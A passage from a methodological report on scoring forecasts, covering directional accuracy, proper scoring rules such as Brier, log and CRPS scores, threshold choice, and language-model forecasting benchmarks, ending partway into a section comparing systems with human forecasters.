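Directional accuracy suits decisions that depend only on the sign of a change and have roughly equal stakes each time. Merton's investor, who must put a fixed sum into either shares or bills, is close to this case. Grading only the sign keeps a few very large price moves from dominating the score, as they can with squared errors. It also works for forecasters who never give a number or a probability.

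For most other decisions, the size of the change matters too. A trader who gains 1% on nine days and loses 15% on the tenth has 90% directional accuracy but ends with less money than at the start. In the study by Mostafa and colleagues, the hybrid model that got 97.6% of directions right at 365 days predicted the size of the returns less accurately than a constant forecast of the average return would have. A portfolio can also make money overall while gaining on fewer than half of days. For news during trading hours, the half of Lopez-Lira and Tang's portfolio that bought companies with good news made money on only 46% of days in the later drift, yet it gained an average of 0.19% a day. (Days on which it held no shares may count as misses, which would lower the 46%.)

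Directional accuracy also ignores how confident forecasters are. If they state probabilities, the evaluator can grade those with a proper scoring rule and keep directional accuracy as a secondary result.

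## Choosing a scoring rule for probabilities

An evaluator who asks for probabilities needs a scoring rule that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. Many rules do this, but they can rank the same two systems in opposite orders. An evaluator who chooses among these rules after seeing the outcomes can therefore still pick the winner.

### What makes a rule proper

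In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their true beliefs. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The expected score is the average score over the possible outcomes, weighted by the forecaster's own probabilities.

The proof for the Brier score takes three lines. Suppose that a forecaster believes an event has probability q but reports p. The squared error is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, so the expected score is

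q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²  
= p² − 2pq + q  
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The report affects only (p − q)², which is zero if p equals q and positive otherwise. Lower scores are better, so only the honest report is optimal.

Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper. Because it ignores confidence, as in the unemployment example, honesty costs nothing but earns nothing either.

Some natural formulas, such as the absolute error (the distance between the probability and the outcome), aren't proper. A forecaster who believes 70% expects an error of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 from reporting 70%, but only 0.30 from reporting 100%, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Squaring the error makes honest reporting the best strategy.

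The main alternative to the Brier score is the log score, also called log loss. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better in this form, though some papers reverse the sign. A 50% forecast always scores 0.693. A 99% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 4.6 if it doesn't. Giving 0% to something that happens scores infinity. The expected score is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which has its minimum only at p = q, so the log score is strictly proper too.

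### Two proper rules, two winners

Suppose that nine out of ten events happen. One forecaster gave every event a 99% chance and another gave every event 80%.

| Forecast | Accuracy | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% throughout | 90% | 0.098 | 0.470 |
| 80% throughout | 90% | 0.100 | 0.362 |

The forecaster who said 99% wins narrowly on the Brier score and loses clearly on the log score. A forecaster who said 90% every time would have beaten both, with a Brier score of 0.090 and a log score of 0.325. Propriety guarantees that the true probability has the best expected score, but it doesn't determine which of two wrong forecasts is worse. Under the Brier score, 99% is the smaller mistake because it is nine points from the truth and 80% is ten points away. Under the log score, 99% is a much larger mistake than 80% because the forecaster gave a 1% chance to an outcome that occurred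 10% of the time.

More data won't necessarily resolve such disagreements. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) cites a result by the economist Andrew Patton that the ranking of two imperfect forecasters can depend on which scoring rule is used, even with an unlimited number of forecasts.

In *Choosing a Strictly Proper Scoring Rule*, Merkle and Steyvers (2013) applied a wide range of strictly proper rules to forecasts of world events and found that the conclusions varied greatly depending on the rule. Other researchers often find that the choice between proper rules hardly affects their conclusions, but Merkle and Steyvers point out that they have usually compared only a few popular rules.

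### When the choice cannot matter

*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) explains the disagreements through the example of someone who uses the forecasts to make a decision. Suppose an event would cause a loss of $1, and protection against it costs θ dollars. Protection is worth buying if the probability of the event is above θ. A bad forecast can lead the user to buy protection needlessly, which wastes θ dollars, or to go without it and suffer the loss, which is 1 − θ dollars worse than having paid for protection.

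The average penalty for these errors at any one threshold θ is a proper scoring rule, and every proper rule for yes-or-no events is a weighted sum of such penalties over different thresholds. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score weights them in proportion to 1 ÷ (θ(1 − θ)), so a threshold of 99% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%.

In the example with ten events, the two forecasts lead to different decisions only if protection costs between 80 and 99 cents. In that range, a user who trusts the 99% forecasts always buys protection and wastes its cost, θ, on the one event in ten that doesn't happen. A user who trusts the 80% forecasts never buys it and is 1 − θ worse off on each of the nine that do. The 99% forecasts are therefore the better guide when protection costs less than 90 cents, and the 80% forecasts when it costs more. The 80% forecaster gets the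 better log score because that score weights the higher costs in this range more heavily.

A Murphy diagram plots each forecaster's average loss at every threshold θ from 0 to 1. If one forecaster's curve is never above the other's, that forecaster wins or ties under every proper rule. For example, someone who said 85% throughout would beat the 80% forecaster under every proper rule that gives weight to thresholds between 80% and 85%, and tie under the rest. If the curves cross, as they do for 80% and 99%, each forecaster wins under some proper rule. To draw the curves, the evaluator only needs to calculate the losses at the probabilities the forecasters stated and just below them.

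In theory, a forecaster who has all of a rival's information and more will win under every proper rule if both use their information perfectly. Ehm and colleagues note that real forecasts are rarely that good. A curve may also be lower throughout one test by chance, so they plot a margin of error around the difference between the curves at each threshold.

### Announcing the score before the forecasts

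Gneiting (2009) argues in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that asking for a forecast and then scoring it with an arbitrary error measure is not meaningful. The evaluator has to disclose the measure beforehand or specify which quantity to forecast, such as the mean or the median of the possible values.

The argument concerns single-number forecasts. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset's value. A statistician who knew how the values were generated always predicted the true mean for the day. An optimist always predicted 5, and a pessimist always predicted 0.05.

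| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Error relative to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |

Gneiting's statistician knew far more than the two rivals but beat them only on squared error, because the statistician forecast the mean. Occasional very high values pulled the mean up to more than twice the median, which is the forecast that minimizes absolute error. If the statistician had known the measure in advance, they would have used the same knowledge to achieve an absolute error of 0.86 and a relative error of 0.75, beating both rivals.

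This argument is weaker for yes-or-no events. Asking for a probability already specifies what to forecast, and under any strictly proper rule a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. Telling forecasters the rule is therefore less important than having the evaluator commit to one before seeing the outcomes. Otherwise, the evaluator could choose the rule that favors one of two imperfect systems.

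Choosing between proper rules for each question would also make the combined rule improper. Suppose the evaluator rescales the Brier and log scores so that a 50% forecast earns 0 and a perfect one earns 1, then credits each forecast with the higher of the two. A forecaster who believes 60% would expect to score 0.087 by reporting 60% and 0.100 by reporting 65%. Exaggerating raises the expected score because the Brier score is higher than the log score when a moderate forecast turns out right, and lower when it turns out wrong.

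### Scoring only the events that happened

A proper rule rewards honesty only if the evaluator counts every question, whatever its outcome. Suppose 100 countries each have a 10% chance of a coup, and ten of them have one. An honest forecaster says 10% for each country and an alarmist says 90%. Over all 100 countries, the honest forecaster has a Brier score of 0.09 and the alarmist 0.73. If the evaluator reviews only the ten coups, the honest forecaster scores 0.81 and the alarmist 0.01.

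Milder selection has a milder effect. If an evaluator drops a random half of the events that didn't happen, the report with the best expected Brier score for a 10% chance is

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.18, or 18%.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes how this happens in public life. The press and the public tend to examine forecasts only after a disaster, so constant warnings are a good strategy for a forecaster's reputation. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, six scientists were tried over the failure to warn the public and convicted of manslaughter. Italy's supreme court acquitted them in 2015.

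Lerch and colleagues simulated a quantity that is only partly predictable. One forecaster knew everything knowable about each case, another knew only the long-run distribution, and an "extremist" knew as much as the first but always added a large constant to the prediction. The table gives their average log scores, calculated from the probability density each forecaster gave to the observed value.

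| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes only |
|---|---|---|
| Well informed | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Long-run distribution | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on extreme outcomes. The reversal happens only if the quantity is hard to predict. When the well-informed forecaster could predict it closely, that forecaster also scored best on extreme outcomes.

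Even an innocent review can mislead in this way. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday and asks whether its sales forecast was good. If the shop checks only days when it sells out early, it will find that its forecasts were too low, even if they are right on average.

Evaluators can safely group questions by forecast instead, for example by checking every event to which a system gave at least 80%. Evaluators who care most about extremes can also give some thresholds more weight. Lerch and colleagues did this with weighted proper scores, including a version of the CRPS, and again ranked the well-informed forecaster first. In their simulations, though, weighted scores were generally no better than ordinary ones at detecting a real difference between forecasters.

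Prizes for first place also undermine proper rules, because they reward rank instead of expected score. Paleka and colleagues imagine a long series of flips of one coin, which is equally likely to favor heads or tails by two to one. The honest forecast for each flip is 50%, which gives a log score of 0.69 (lower is better). One rival forecasts a 67% chance of heads on every flip, and another forecasts 33%. Depending on which side the coin favors, one rival will average about 0.64 and the other about 0.87. The honest forecaster's score is better than either rival's expected score, but one of the rivals will almost always win a long contest.

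### What a Brier score depends on

A Brier score means little without the base rate. A forecaster who can't tell one question from another and always answers with the base rate b scores b(1 − b), which is 0.25 if half the events happen and 0.0475 if 5% do.

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested six language models on resolved Polymarket questions without letting them search for news. On the later half of the questions, always answering with the base rate would have scored about 0.216. Four Claude models scored 0.183 to 0.192, an improvement of only 0.024 to 0.033. The larger of two Qwen models scored 0.210, which was statistically indistinguishable from the base rate's score, although well below the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The base-rate comparison is slightly too strict, because Li, Li and Cong calculated the base rate from the outcomes of the test questions,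 which no forecaster could have known.

The mix of questions also affects how much each skill counts. Paleka and colleagues consider a test in which half the questions have a 50% base rate and half have a 5% base rate. A system that predicts the 5% questions perfectly but only gives the base rate on the others gets a Brier score of 0.125. A system that only gives the base rate on the 5% questions but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the others scores about 0.10. Lower scores are better, so the second system ranks higher, even though its skill on the 50% questions is modest.

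Scores from different tests are comparable only if the evaluator adjusts them for difficulty. On Yang and colleagues' Prophet Arena benchmark, GPT-5 scored 0.179 on a set of mostly sports events and 0.128 on a subset with equal numbers of sports, entertainment, politics and other events. The five models compared ranked in the same order on both, so the difference in scores mostly reflects the change in questions.

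### Why calibration is not enough

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. It helps find overconfidence but makes a poor main score. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. One forecaster gives each cardinal a 1% chance. Another gives 10% to each of five favorites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest.

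| Forecaster | Average calibration error | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for everyone | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.056 |
| Five favorites | 0.0098 | 0.0085 | 0.032 |

The forecaster who gives everyone 1% is perfectly calibrated, since exactly one cardinal in 100 wins, but the forecasts contain no information about which one. The second forecaster looks badly calibrated, because one of the five cardinals given 10% won, a rate of 20%. But the second set of forecasts is more useful, and it does better on both proper scores.

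### Wrong outcomes and the log score

If a question is resolved incorrectly, the log score can penalize a 99.9% forecast by 6.9, as much as ten 50% forecasts combined. The Brier penalty can't exceed 1 on any question.

These errors also change which reported probability scores best. Paleka and colleagues assume that true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100% and that the evaluator gets a fixed share of the outcomes wrong at random. If that share is 5%, close to the error rate estimated earlier for questions that language models resolved, an honest forecaster averages 0.550. A forecaster who hides what they know by never going below 9% or above 91% does slightly better, averaging 0.545.

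Evaluators usually protect against this by capping forecasts, for example by treating every forecast above 99% as 99% and every forecast below 1% as 1%. The capped score is still proper, but not strictly proper, because forecasts beyond the cap all score the same. The evaluator must set the cap in advance because it can change the winner. In the example with ten events, a cap at 95% would improve the bolder forecaster's log score from 0.470 to 0.346, which beats the cautious forecaster's 0.362.

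### Rankings on Prophet Arena

Yang and colleagues ranked 23 models and model settings, along with the market price, by three metrics. To calculate the return, they simulated betting $1 on each yes-or-no market, choosing the side that was better value given the model's forecast, and averaged the payouts. The forecasts date from 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

| Model | Brier score | Rank by calibration | Return per $1 |
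|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 0.184 (1st) | 4th | $0.943 (6th) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning effort | 0.188 (4th) | 2nd | $0.869 (19th) |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 (6th) | 5th | $0.864 (21st) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.193 (10th) | 11th | $0.982 (1st) |
| GPT-4o | 0.198 (16th) | 12th | $0.970 (2nd) |

Someone who chose the metric after seeing this table could present Claude Opus 4.1 as the best forecaster or as an average one. But much of the ranking by return may be luck. The margin of error for Claude Opus 4.1 is ±$0.093, and its range overlaps with that of Grok-4 in 21st place. Every model lost money, and the model ranked first by return lost the least.

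The Brier score and betting return can also disagree for reasons other than luck. Suppose an event has a true probability of 60% and the market price is 50 cents. A forecast of 45% has a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 90% (0.26 against 0.33). But the 45% forecast leads to a bet on "no", which loses 10 cents per contract on average, while the 90% forecast leads to a bet on "yes", which gains 10 cents. Return resembles accuracy with the market price as the threshold instead of 50%, so it also doesn't measure confidence.

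### Training on the score

Developers can also train a model to do well on a particular score. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of proper rule affects the result. They trained five copies of an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, on 7,076 resolved questions. Each copy answered every question eight times, and training reinforced the answers that scored above the average for that question. The copies differed only in the scoring rule. Two of the rules were variants of the Brier score that gave extra weight to some thresholds. The researchers then tested all five copies on 965 new questions.

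| Rule used in training | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.513 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.519 | 0.057 |
| Spherical (another strictly proper rule) | 0.1680 | 0.527 | 0.054 |
| Extra weight on low thresholds | 0.1677 | 0.522 | 0.045 |
| Extra weight near 50% | 0.1731 | 0.554 | 0.095 |
| No training | 0.1861 | 0.559 | 0.110 |

The model trained on the Brier score has the best Brier score, and the one trained on the log score has the best log score, but this pattern is not robust. When Turtel and colleagues repeated these two conditions with three random starting points each, the log-trained models did slightly better on both scores, averaging 0.1651 against 0.1662 on the Brier score. When they counted only one answer per question, the model trained with extra weight on low thresholds did best on both scores.

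The model trained on the rule with extra weight near 50% differed more clearly, with about twice the calibration error of the log-trained model. This makes sense because that rule barely penalizes errors near 0% or 100%. The experiment used one base model and one set of questions, but it suggests that a developer gains little from knowing whether the evaluator will use the Brier or the log score, and could gain more from knowing about an unusual weighting.

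### Matching the rule to the use

Bickel (2007) observed in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* that there was relatively little guidance on which strictly proper rule to use. Decision thresholds can guide the choice, because a good rule gives most weight to the probabilities at which the forecasts would change somebody's decision.

For a public benchmark, where nobody knows what decisions the forecasts will inform, the Brier score is a sensible default because it weights all decision thresholds equally and limits how much a wrong outcome can affect the score. The evaluator also has to decide how to average the scores. Prophet Arena's events contain 72,136 separate markets, and Yang and colleagues average within each event first so that the events with the most markets don't dominate the result.

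The log score is better if the difference between 1% and 0.01% matters, as it does for an insurer or for someone who repeatedly bets a large share of their money. Suppose a system gives only forecasts of 0% or 100% and is wrong once in 100 questions. Its Brier score is an excellent 0.01, but a gambler who stakes everything on each forecast will go broke at the first mistake. The system's log score is infinite unless the evaluator caps it.

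If the forecasts serve a single decision with known costs, the evaluator can score that decision directly. Suppose a town can spend $20,000 on flood barriers to prevent $100,000 of damage. It should put them up when the probability of a flood exceeds 20%, so the score gives a penalty of 0.2 for each false alarm and 0.8 for each missed flood. This score is proper but not strictly proper, so the evaluator should also report the Brier score to show how accurate the probabilities are. For a trading system, the return is the natural choice, but returns are noisy, so the test must be long.

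Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration. An evaluator can report all three and still name one in advance to decide the ranking. If the evaluator publishes every forecast with its outcome, readers can draw the Murphy diagram and see whether another proper rule would have produced a different winner.

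## Forecasts of quantities: choosing thresholds or scoring the whole distribution

Many forecasts are about a number, such as next month's inflation or the number of hurricanes in a season. An evaluator can turn such a forecast into a yes-or-no question by picking a threshold, such as "at least seven hurricanes", and then use the Brier score. A forecast of "up" or "down" works the same way, with the threshold at zero change. Or the evaluator can ask for probabilities across the whole range of possible values and score all of them. The result then doesn't depend on a single threshold, but the evaluator still has to decide how much each part of the range should count.

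### What moving the threshold changes

Suppose a season averages seven hurricanes and the count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. At least seven form in 55% of seasons, at least ten in 17% and at least 13 in 3%. A forecaster who always gave these base rates would average Brier scores of 0.25, 0.14 and 0.03, where lower is better. Raising the threshold from seven to 13 therefore cuts the score by a factor of about nine without improving the forecasts.

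The choice of threshold can also determine which forecaster scores better. Suppose Forecaster A gives probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20% to five, six and seven hurricanes, Forecaster B spreads the probability more widely, from four to nine, and seven hurricanes form.

| Question | A's forecast | B's forecast | Answer | A's squared error | B's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5? | 100% | 90% | Yes | 0.00 | 0.01 |
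| At least 6? | 80% | 70% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| At least 7? | 20% | 40% | Yes | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| At least 8? | 0% | 20% | No | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| At least 9? | 0% | 10% | No | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Total | | | | 0.68 | 0.51 |

A wins at four of the five thresholds, and B wins only at the threshold of seven. An evaluator who chose the threshold after the season could name either as the better forecaster.

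### Adding up every threshold

The totals in the last row are the two forecasters' continuous ranked probability scores (CRPS). For a quantity that can take any value, the sum becomes an integral:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the quantity will be z or less, y is the outcome, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y ≤ z and 0 otherwise. At each z, the expression inside the integral is the Brier score for the question of whether the quantity will be z or less. A lower CRPS is better, and CRPS is in the same units as the quantity. B has the better CRPS because A's one large error outweighs its four small advantages.

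Forecasters rarely write down a whole distribution. They usually give a few percentiles, and the evaluator scores each with the pinball loss. If q is the forecast for the percentile at level τ (0.9 for the 90th), the loss is

τ × (y − q) if the outcome is above q  
(1 − τ) × (q − y) if the outcome is below q.

If a forecaster's 90th percentile is 10 hurricanes, the pinball loss is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 for an outcome of 14 and 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 for an outcome of 6. With these weights, forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting the value they think the outcome has a 10% chance of exceeding. Doubling the pinball losses and averaging them over evenly spaced percentiles approximates the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

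### Better models with worse forecasts

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes a benchmark that takes its questions from Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations build cities, trade and fight. A language model reads a report on the game at turn 60 and forecasts what happens later. Some questions ask about a threshold, such as whether a civilization will have more than 25 cities at turn 240, and others ask for the number itself. Of nine models that Lee and colleagues compared in detail, GPT-5.1 had the best Brier score on the yes-or-no questions, but o3 had the best CRPS on the quantities.

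In a companion study, the same three researchers asked whether more capable models forecast quantities better. They evaluated 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, and measured capability with an index that combines many benchmarks. Each main comparison used 26 to 29 of them, because some models gave too few usable forecasts on some tasks. Each model gave the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles for six quantities, such as a civilization's treasury or population.

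More capable models tended to have better CRPS results at the shortest horizon, 30 turns (rank correlation +0.67), but worse ones at the longest, 210 turns (−0.42).

For the four quantities that often fall during a game, the researchers then turned the same percentiles into probabilities of exceeding a threshold, set at the median outcome for each quantity and turn. The correlation between capability and Brier performance was +0.50, compared with −0.51 for CRPS. More capable models had better Brier scores at every horizon, but the relationship was statistically significant only from 120 to 180 turns ahead.

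To find the cause, the researchers simulated 50 epidemics. Models received 60 days of rising case numbers, without being told what the numbers represented, and forecast up to 210 days ahead. At some point after the 60 days, a simulated intervention cut transmission by 30% to 70%. Again, the more capable models had worse CRPS, with a correlation of −0.57. As a control, the researchers used series that grew in a straight line before a similar sudden fall, and the more capable models did no worse on these. The study describes this control's correlation as null in one place and as above +0.5 in others. A fall alone is therefore not enough to cause the problem, which seems to require accelerating growth that is later interrupted.

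Real measles data gave a similar result. The researchers used 1,339 series, each covering one US state in one season between 1928 and 1962, before the vaccine. The correlation was −0.40 at 16 weeks ahead and −0.41 at 20 weeks. They found no such effect for influenza. Flu seasons also rise quickly and then fall, so this counts against a simple version of the explanation.

### The cost of a very high 90th percentile

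More capable models detected the growth and raised their upper percentiles to allow for much more growth, while their 10th percentile stayed about as well calibrated as before. An invented example shows why the two scores react so differently. Two forecasters predict weekly cases with the same 10th, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles (50, 80, 100 and 150 cases) but different 90th percentiles, and 100 cases occur.

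| 90th percentile | Brier score for "more than 150 cases" | CRPS | CRPS on a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 cases | 0.06 | 13 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 cases | 0.06 | 405 | 0.27 |

Both forecasters gave a 25% chance of more than 150 cases, so they tie on the Brier score. On CRPS, the forecaster with the higher 90th percentile does about 30 times worse. CRPS isn't biased against high forecasts, though, because that forecaster would have had the better score, 5,125 against 7,853, if the outbreak had reached 8,000 cases. The higher percentile gives a better CRPS on average if the chance of such an outbreak is more than about one in eight.

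For the measles forecasts, the researchers tried Brier thresholds from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the actual outcomes, and more capable models scored better at all of them. CRPS adds up the Brier score over every threshold, so most of the extra penalty probably came from thresholds above nearly all the actual outcomes.

The more capable models forecast the upper range at least as well as the others. At 16 weeks, only 21% of measles outcomes on average were below the models' 90th percentiles, when 90% should have been, and the more capable models came closer to 90%. They more often correctly allowed for very high case counts, but the scoring rule penalized them heavily when cases stayed low.

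### How strong the evidence is

With 28 models, a correlation of −0.42 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.69 to −0.05, so the true relationship could be strong or almost absent. Many of the models are also closely related. When the researchers kept only the most capable model from each of 16 product lines, the correlation strengthened to −0.68 in the game and −0.53 for measles. But dropping the three Mistral models, two of which were the same model under different names, halved the measles correlation to −0.20.

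The game result also depends heavily on the treasury. The correlation at 210 turns was −0.46 for the treasury, −0.36 for territory, close to −0.1 for population and cities, and +0.22 for technologies, which a civilization can't lose in this test. Without the treasury, the overall correlation was −0.26 and no longer statistically significant.

The researchers' intervals account for variation in the choice of models but not in the choice of games. Each horizon has roughly 330 questions, which matches six quantities for five civilizations in each of the benchmark's 11 games. A single war could affect dozens of answers, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

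They also tested COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation, and found the same pattern. But they chose these cases because growth had already reversed, so any forecaster who expected growth to continue would score poorly. They acknowledge that these cases can't show how often models fail in practice. The measles data are better evidence because the researchers included every season with enough data and a peak above 50 cases, however severe it was.

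Most of the models were given unlabeled numbers, whereas a health agency would name the disease. Naming COVID-19 removed the problem, and naming the subject reduced it for measles and house prices. Memory may explain part of the improvement, since a model told that a series is COVID-19 may recall how it went. Naming the subject didn't help with hyperinflation, even though models correctly described the crisis in answer to 46 of 48 direct questions. In its forecasts of Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform could end the inflation, but its medians were about seven million times too high.

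A search found no direct reply to the companion study. The closest independent evidence is *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 mostly newer models on 475 Freeciv worlds, with horizons of up to 300 turns. Its published scores give a rank correlation of about +0.84 between general capability and skill at forecasting quantities.

This result doesn't refute the earlier one, because the grading rule was different. Li and colleagues scored treasury and population on a log scale and limited how much any one group of forecasts could lower a model's score, both of which reduce the penalty for enormous overshoots. They also changed the game to make wars easier to end and gave models information about each civilization's current plans. Scoring the forecasts from both benchmarks under both rules would show how much of the disagreement comes from the scoring.

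### CRPS and the choice of scale

With CRPS, the evaluator doesn't have to choose one threshold, because the score gives equal weight to every unit of the range. The stretch from 5,000 to 10,000 cases therefore counts 50 times as much as the stretch from 100 to 200. If the evaluator takes logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes before scoring, the two stretches count equally, because each is a doubling. In the example with two forecasters, taking logarithms reduces the penalty for the very high percentile from a factor of 31 to 2.3.

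The score is proper on both the ordinary scale and the log scale. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, compared the two using COVID-19 forecasts from seven models for 32 European locations. The ranking changed between scales, but the organizers' recommended combined forecast came first on both. On the ordinary scale, models were penalized most for predicting further growth after a peak. On the log scale, that error mattered less, and missing the start of a new wave mattered more.

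The main failure reported in the companion study, overshooting after growth breaks, is therefore the kind that ordinary CRPS penalizes most. A log scale might weaken the result, though a median forecast seven million times too high would still score very badly. A hospital paying for beds should probably use the ordinary scale, because its costs depend on the number of patients. Someone trying to detect whether an epidemic is doubling has more reason to use the log scale.

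The log of zero is undefined, so evaluators usually add a small constant to every count before taking logs. That constant is also part of the grading rule. Bosse and colleagues added 1 and found that adding 0.001 instead would have given the smallest locations the most weight.

Other adjustments can make the score improper. *Dr-CiK*, a benchmark for forecasting with background research, divides the CRPS by the average size of the actual outcomes (*Dr-CiK*, 2026). Bosse and colleagues warn against scaling by an outcome that forecasters couldn't have known. Suppose a forecaster thinks that 10 and 100 are equally likely. If the evaluator divides the CRPS by whichever occurs, the best expected score comes from giving 10 a probability of

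(0.5 ÷ 10) ÷ (0.5 ÷ 10 + 0.5 ÷ 100) = 0.91, or 91%.

Taking the log of the scores, instead of taking the log of the forecasts and outcomes before scoring, can reward overconfidence. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) uses a geometric mean to combine CRPS results across variables, which carries some of the same risk because a geometric mean averages the logs of the scores.

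The mean and median of the same scores can give very different results. In another part of the companion study, the researchers tested Llama 3.1 405B on simulated epidemics in populations of at most a million. For the version trained to follow instructions, the median CRPS at 210 days was about 23,000, but the mean was about 4 × 10⁵⁴ because a few forecasts gave enormous values. An evaluator who switched to the median after seeing that mean would have a sensible reason, but would also hide the worst failures.

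### A rule fixed in advance and still wrong

FluSight, a series of flu-forecasting contests run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), shows that choosing a metric in advance doesn't fix its flaws. The organizers finalized their scoring rule before the 2015–16 contest and kept it in the following seasons, according to *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health*.

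Teams gave a probability for each possible answer, such as each week in which the flu season might peak. To give credit for near misses, the organizers added the probabilities for the correct week and the weeks on either side, then took the logarithm. For the share of doctor visits due to flu-like illness, they added the probabilities for all values within half a percentage point of the correct one. They called this the multibin log score. Higher scores are better, and a perfect score is zero.

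Bracher (2019), in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score*, showed that the rule was improper. Suppose a team thinks that the peak is equally likely to come in week 3, 4 or 5. If it reports those probabilities, its expected score is

(ln(2/3) + ln(1) + ln(2/3)) ÷ 3 = −0.27.

If the team claims to be certain of week 4, it gets a perfect score of zero for all three weeks, so it does better by pretending to know the answer.

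Bracher then altered real forecasts that a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory had submitted in 2016–17, choosing the changes that would maximize the expected score if the original forecasts were right. The average score improved for all seven quantities in the contest. For flu-like illness one week ahead, it rose from −0.30 to −0.19, even though the altered forecasts had strange gaps between the values given nonzero probability. Bracher doubted that teams had cheated deliberately, but noted that anyone who tuned a model to the contest's score could have drifted toward such forecasts without noticing.

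According to *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units*, the CDC changed its scoring rule starting with the 2019–20 season because of this criticism and the response to it. The new rule counted only the probability that a forecast gave to the correct answer.

CRPS would also have given credit for near misses, without rewarding false certainty. In the three-week example, the honest forecast has an expected CRPS of 0.44, while a forecast that claims certainty about week 4 has an expected CRPS of 0.67 (lower is better).

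### When a threshold is right

A threshold is the right choice when a decision depends on it. If a hospital has 500 beds and must decide whether to open another ward, "Will more than 500 patients need a bed?" is a better question than one about the exact number. A forecast can be wrong by 200 patients without harming that decision, as long as it is on the correct side of 500.

If the decision is how much to prepare, scoring a single percentile may be more useful. *Distributional Forecasting of EU Asylum Applications with Dynamic Multivariate Count Models* (2026) scores forecasts with the CRPS, and also with the pinball loss at the 95th percentile because governments have to plan for unusually high numbers. The penalty under this pinball loss is 0.95 per application when the forecast is too low and 0.05 per application when it is too high. This suits a planner who considers being one place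 short 19 times as bad as having one place empty. If the ratio is four to one, the planner should use the 80th percentile instead.

An evaluator with no particular decision in mind can set thresholds from data that predate the test, such as the 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of the past ten years, and publish the base rate for each. The companion study recommends either scoring the whole distribution with a score such as CRPS or using the Brier score at several thresholds in the upper range.

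For a test on hospital admissions, the plan could say:

Each system gives the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles for the number of patients, and a separate probability that the number will exceed 500. The main score is the Brier score for that probability. The evaluator also reports the average pinball loss over the five percentiles, on the ordinary scale and after taking the log of one plus the number of patients. All averages are means and include extreme forecasts.

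## Comparing a system with markets, human forecasters and other systems

The same forecasts can beat one group of people and lose to another. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested language models on 464 Metaculus questions. The best models appeared to have better Brier scores than the site's human crowd, but they did significantly worse than a group of experts.

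To call a system "as good as humans", an evaluator has to choose which humans to compare it with, whether they work alone or together, when they forecast and what information they can see. The evaluator also has to decide how small a difference counts as a tie. Making any of these choices after seeing the scores can turn a loss into a tie or a win.

### Early claims

In *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters* (2024), Phan and colleagues backtested a forecasting system on 177 Metaculus questions. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the system's raw Brier score was 0.0999, worse than the crowd's 0.0952. After Platt scaling, a correction for forecasts that are systematically too cautious or too bold, its score was 0.0934, better than the crowd's. Platt scaling multiplies the logarithm of the odds by one constant and adds another. For example, with a multiplier of 1.5 and nothing added, 80% becomes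 89%.

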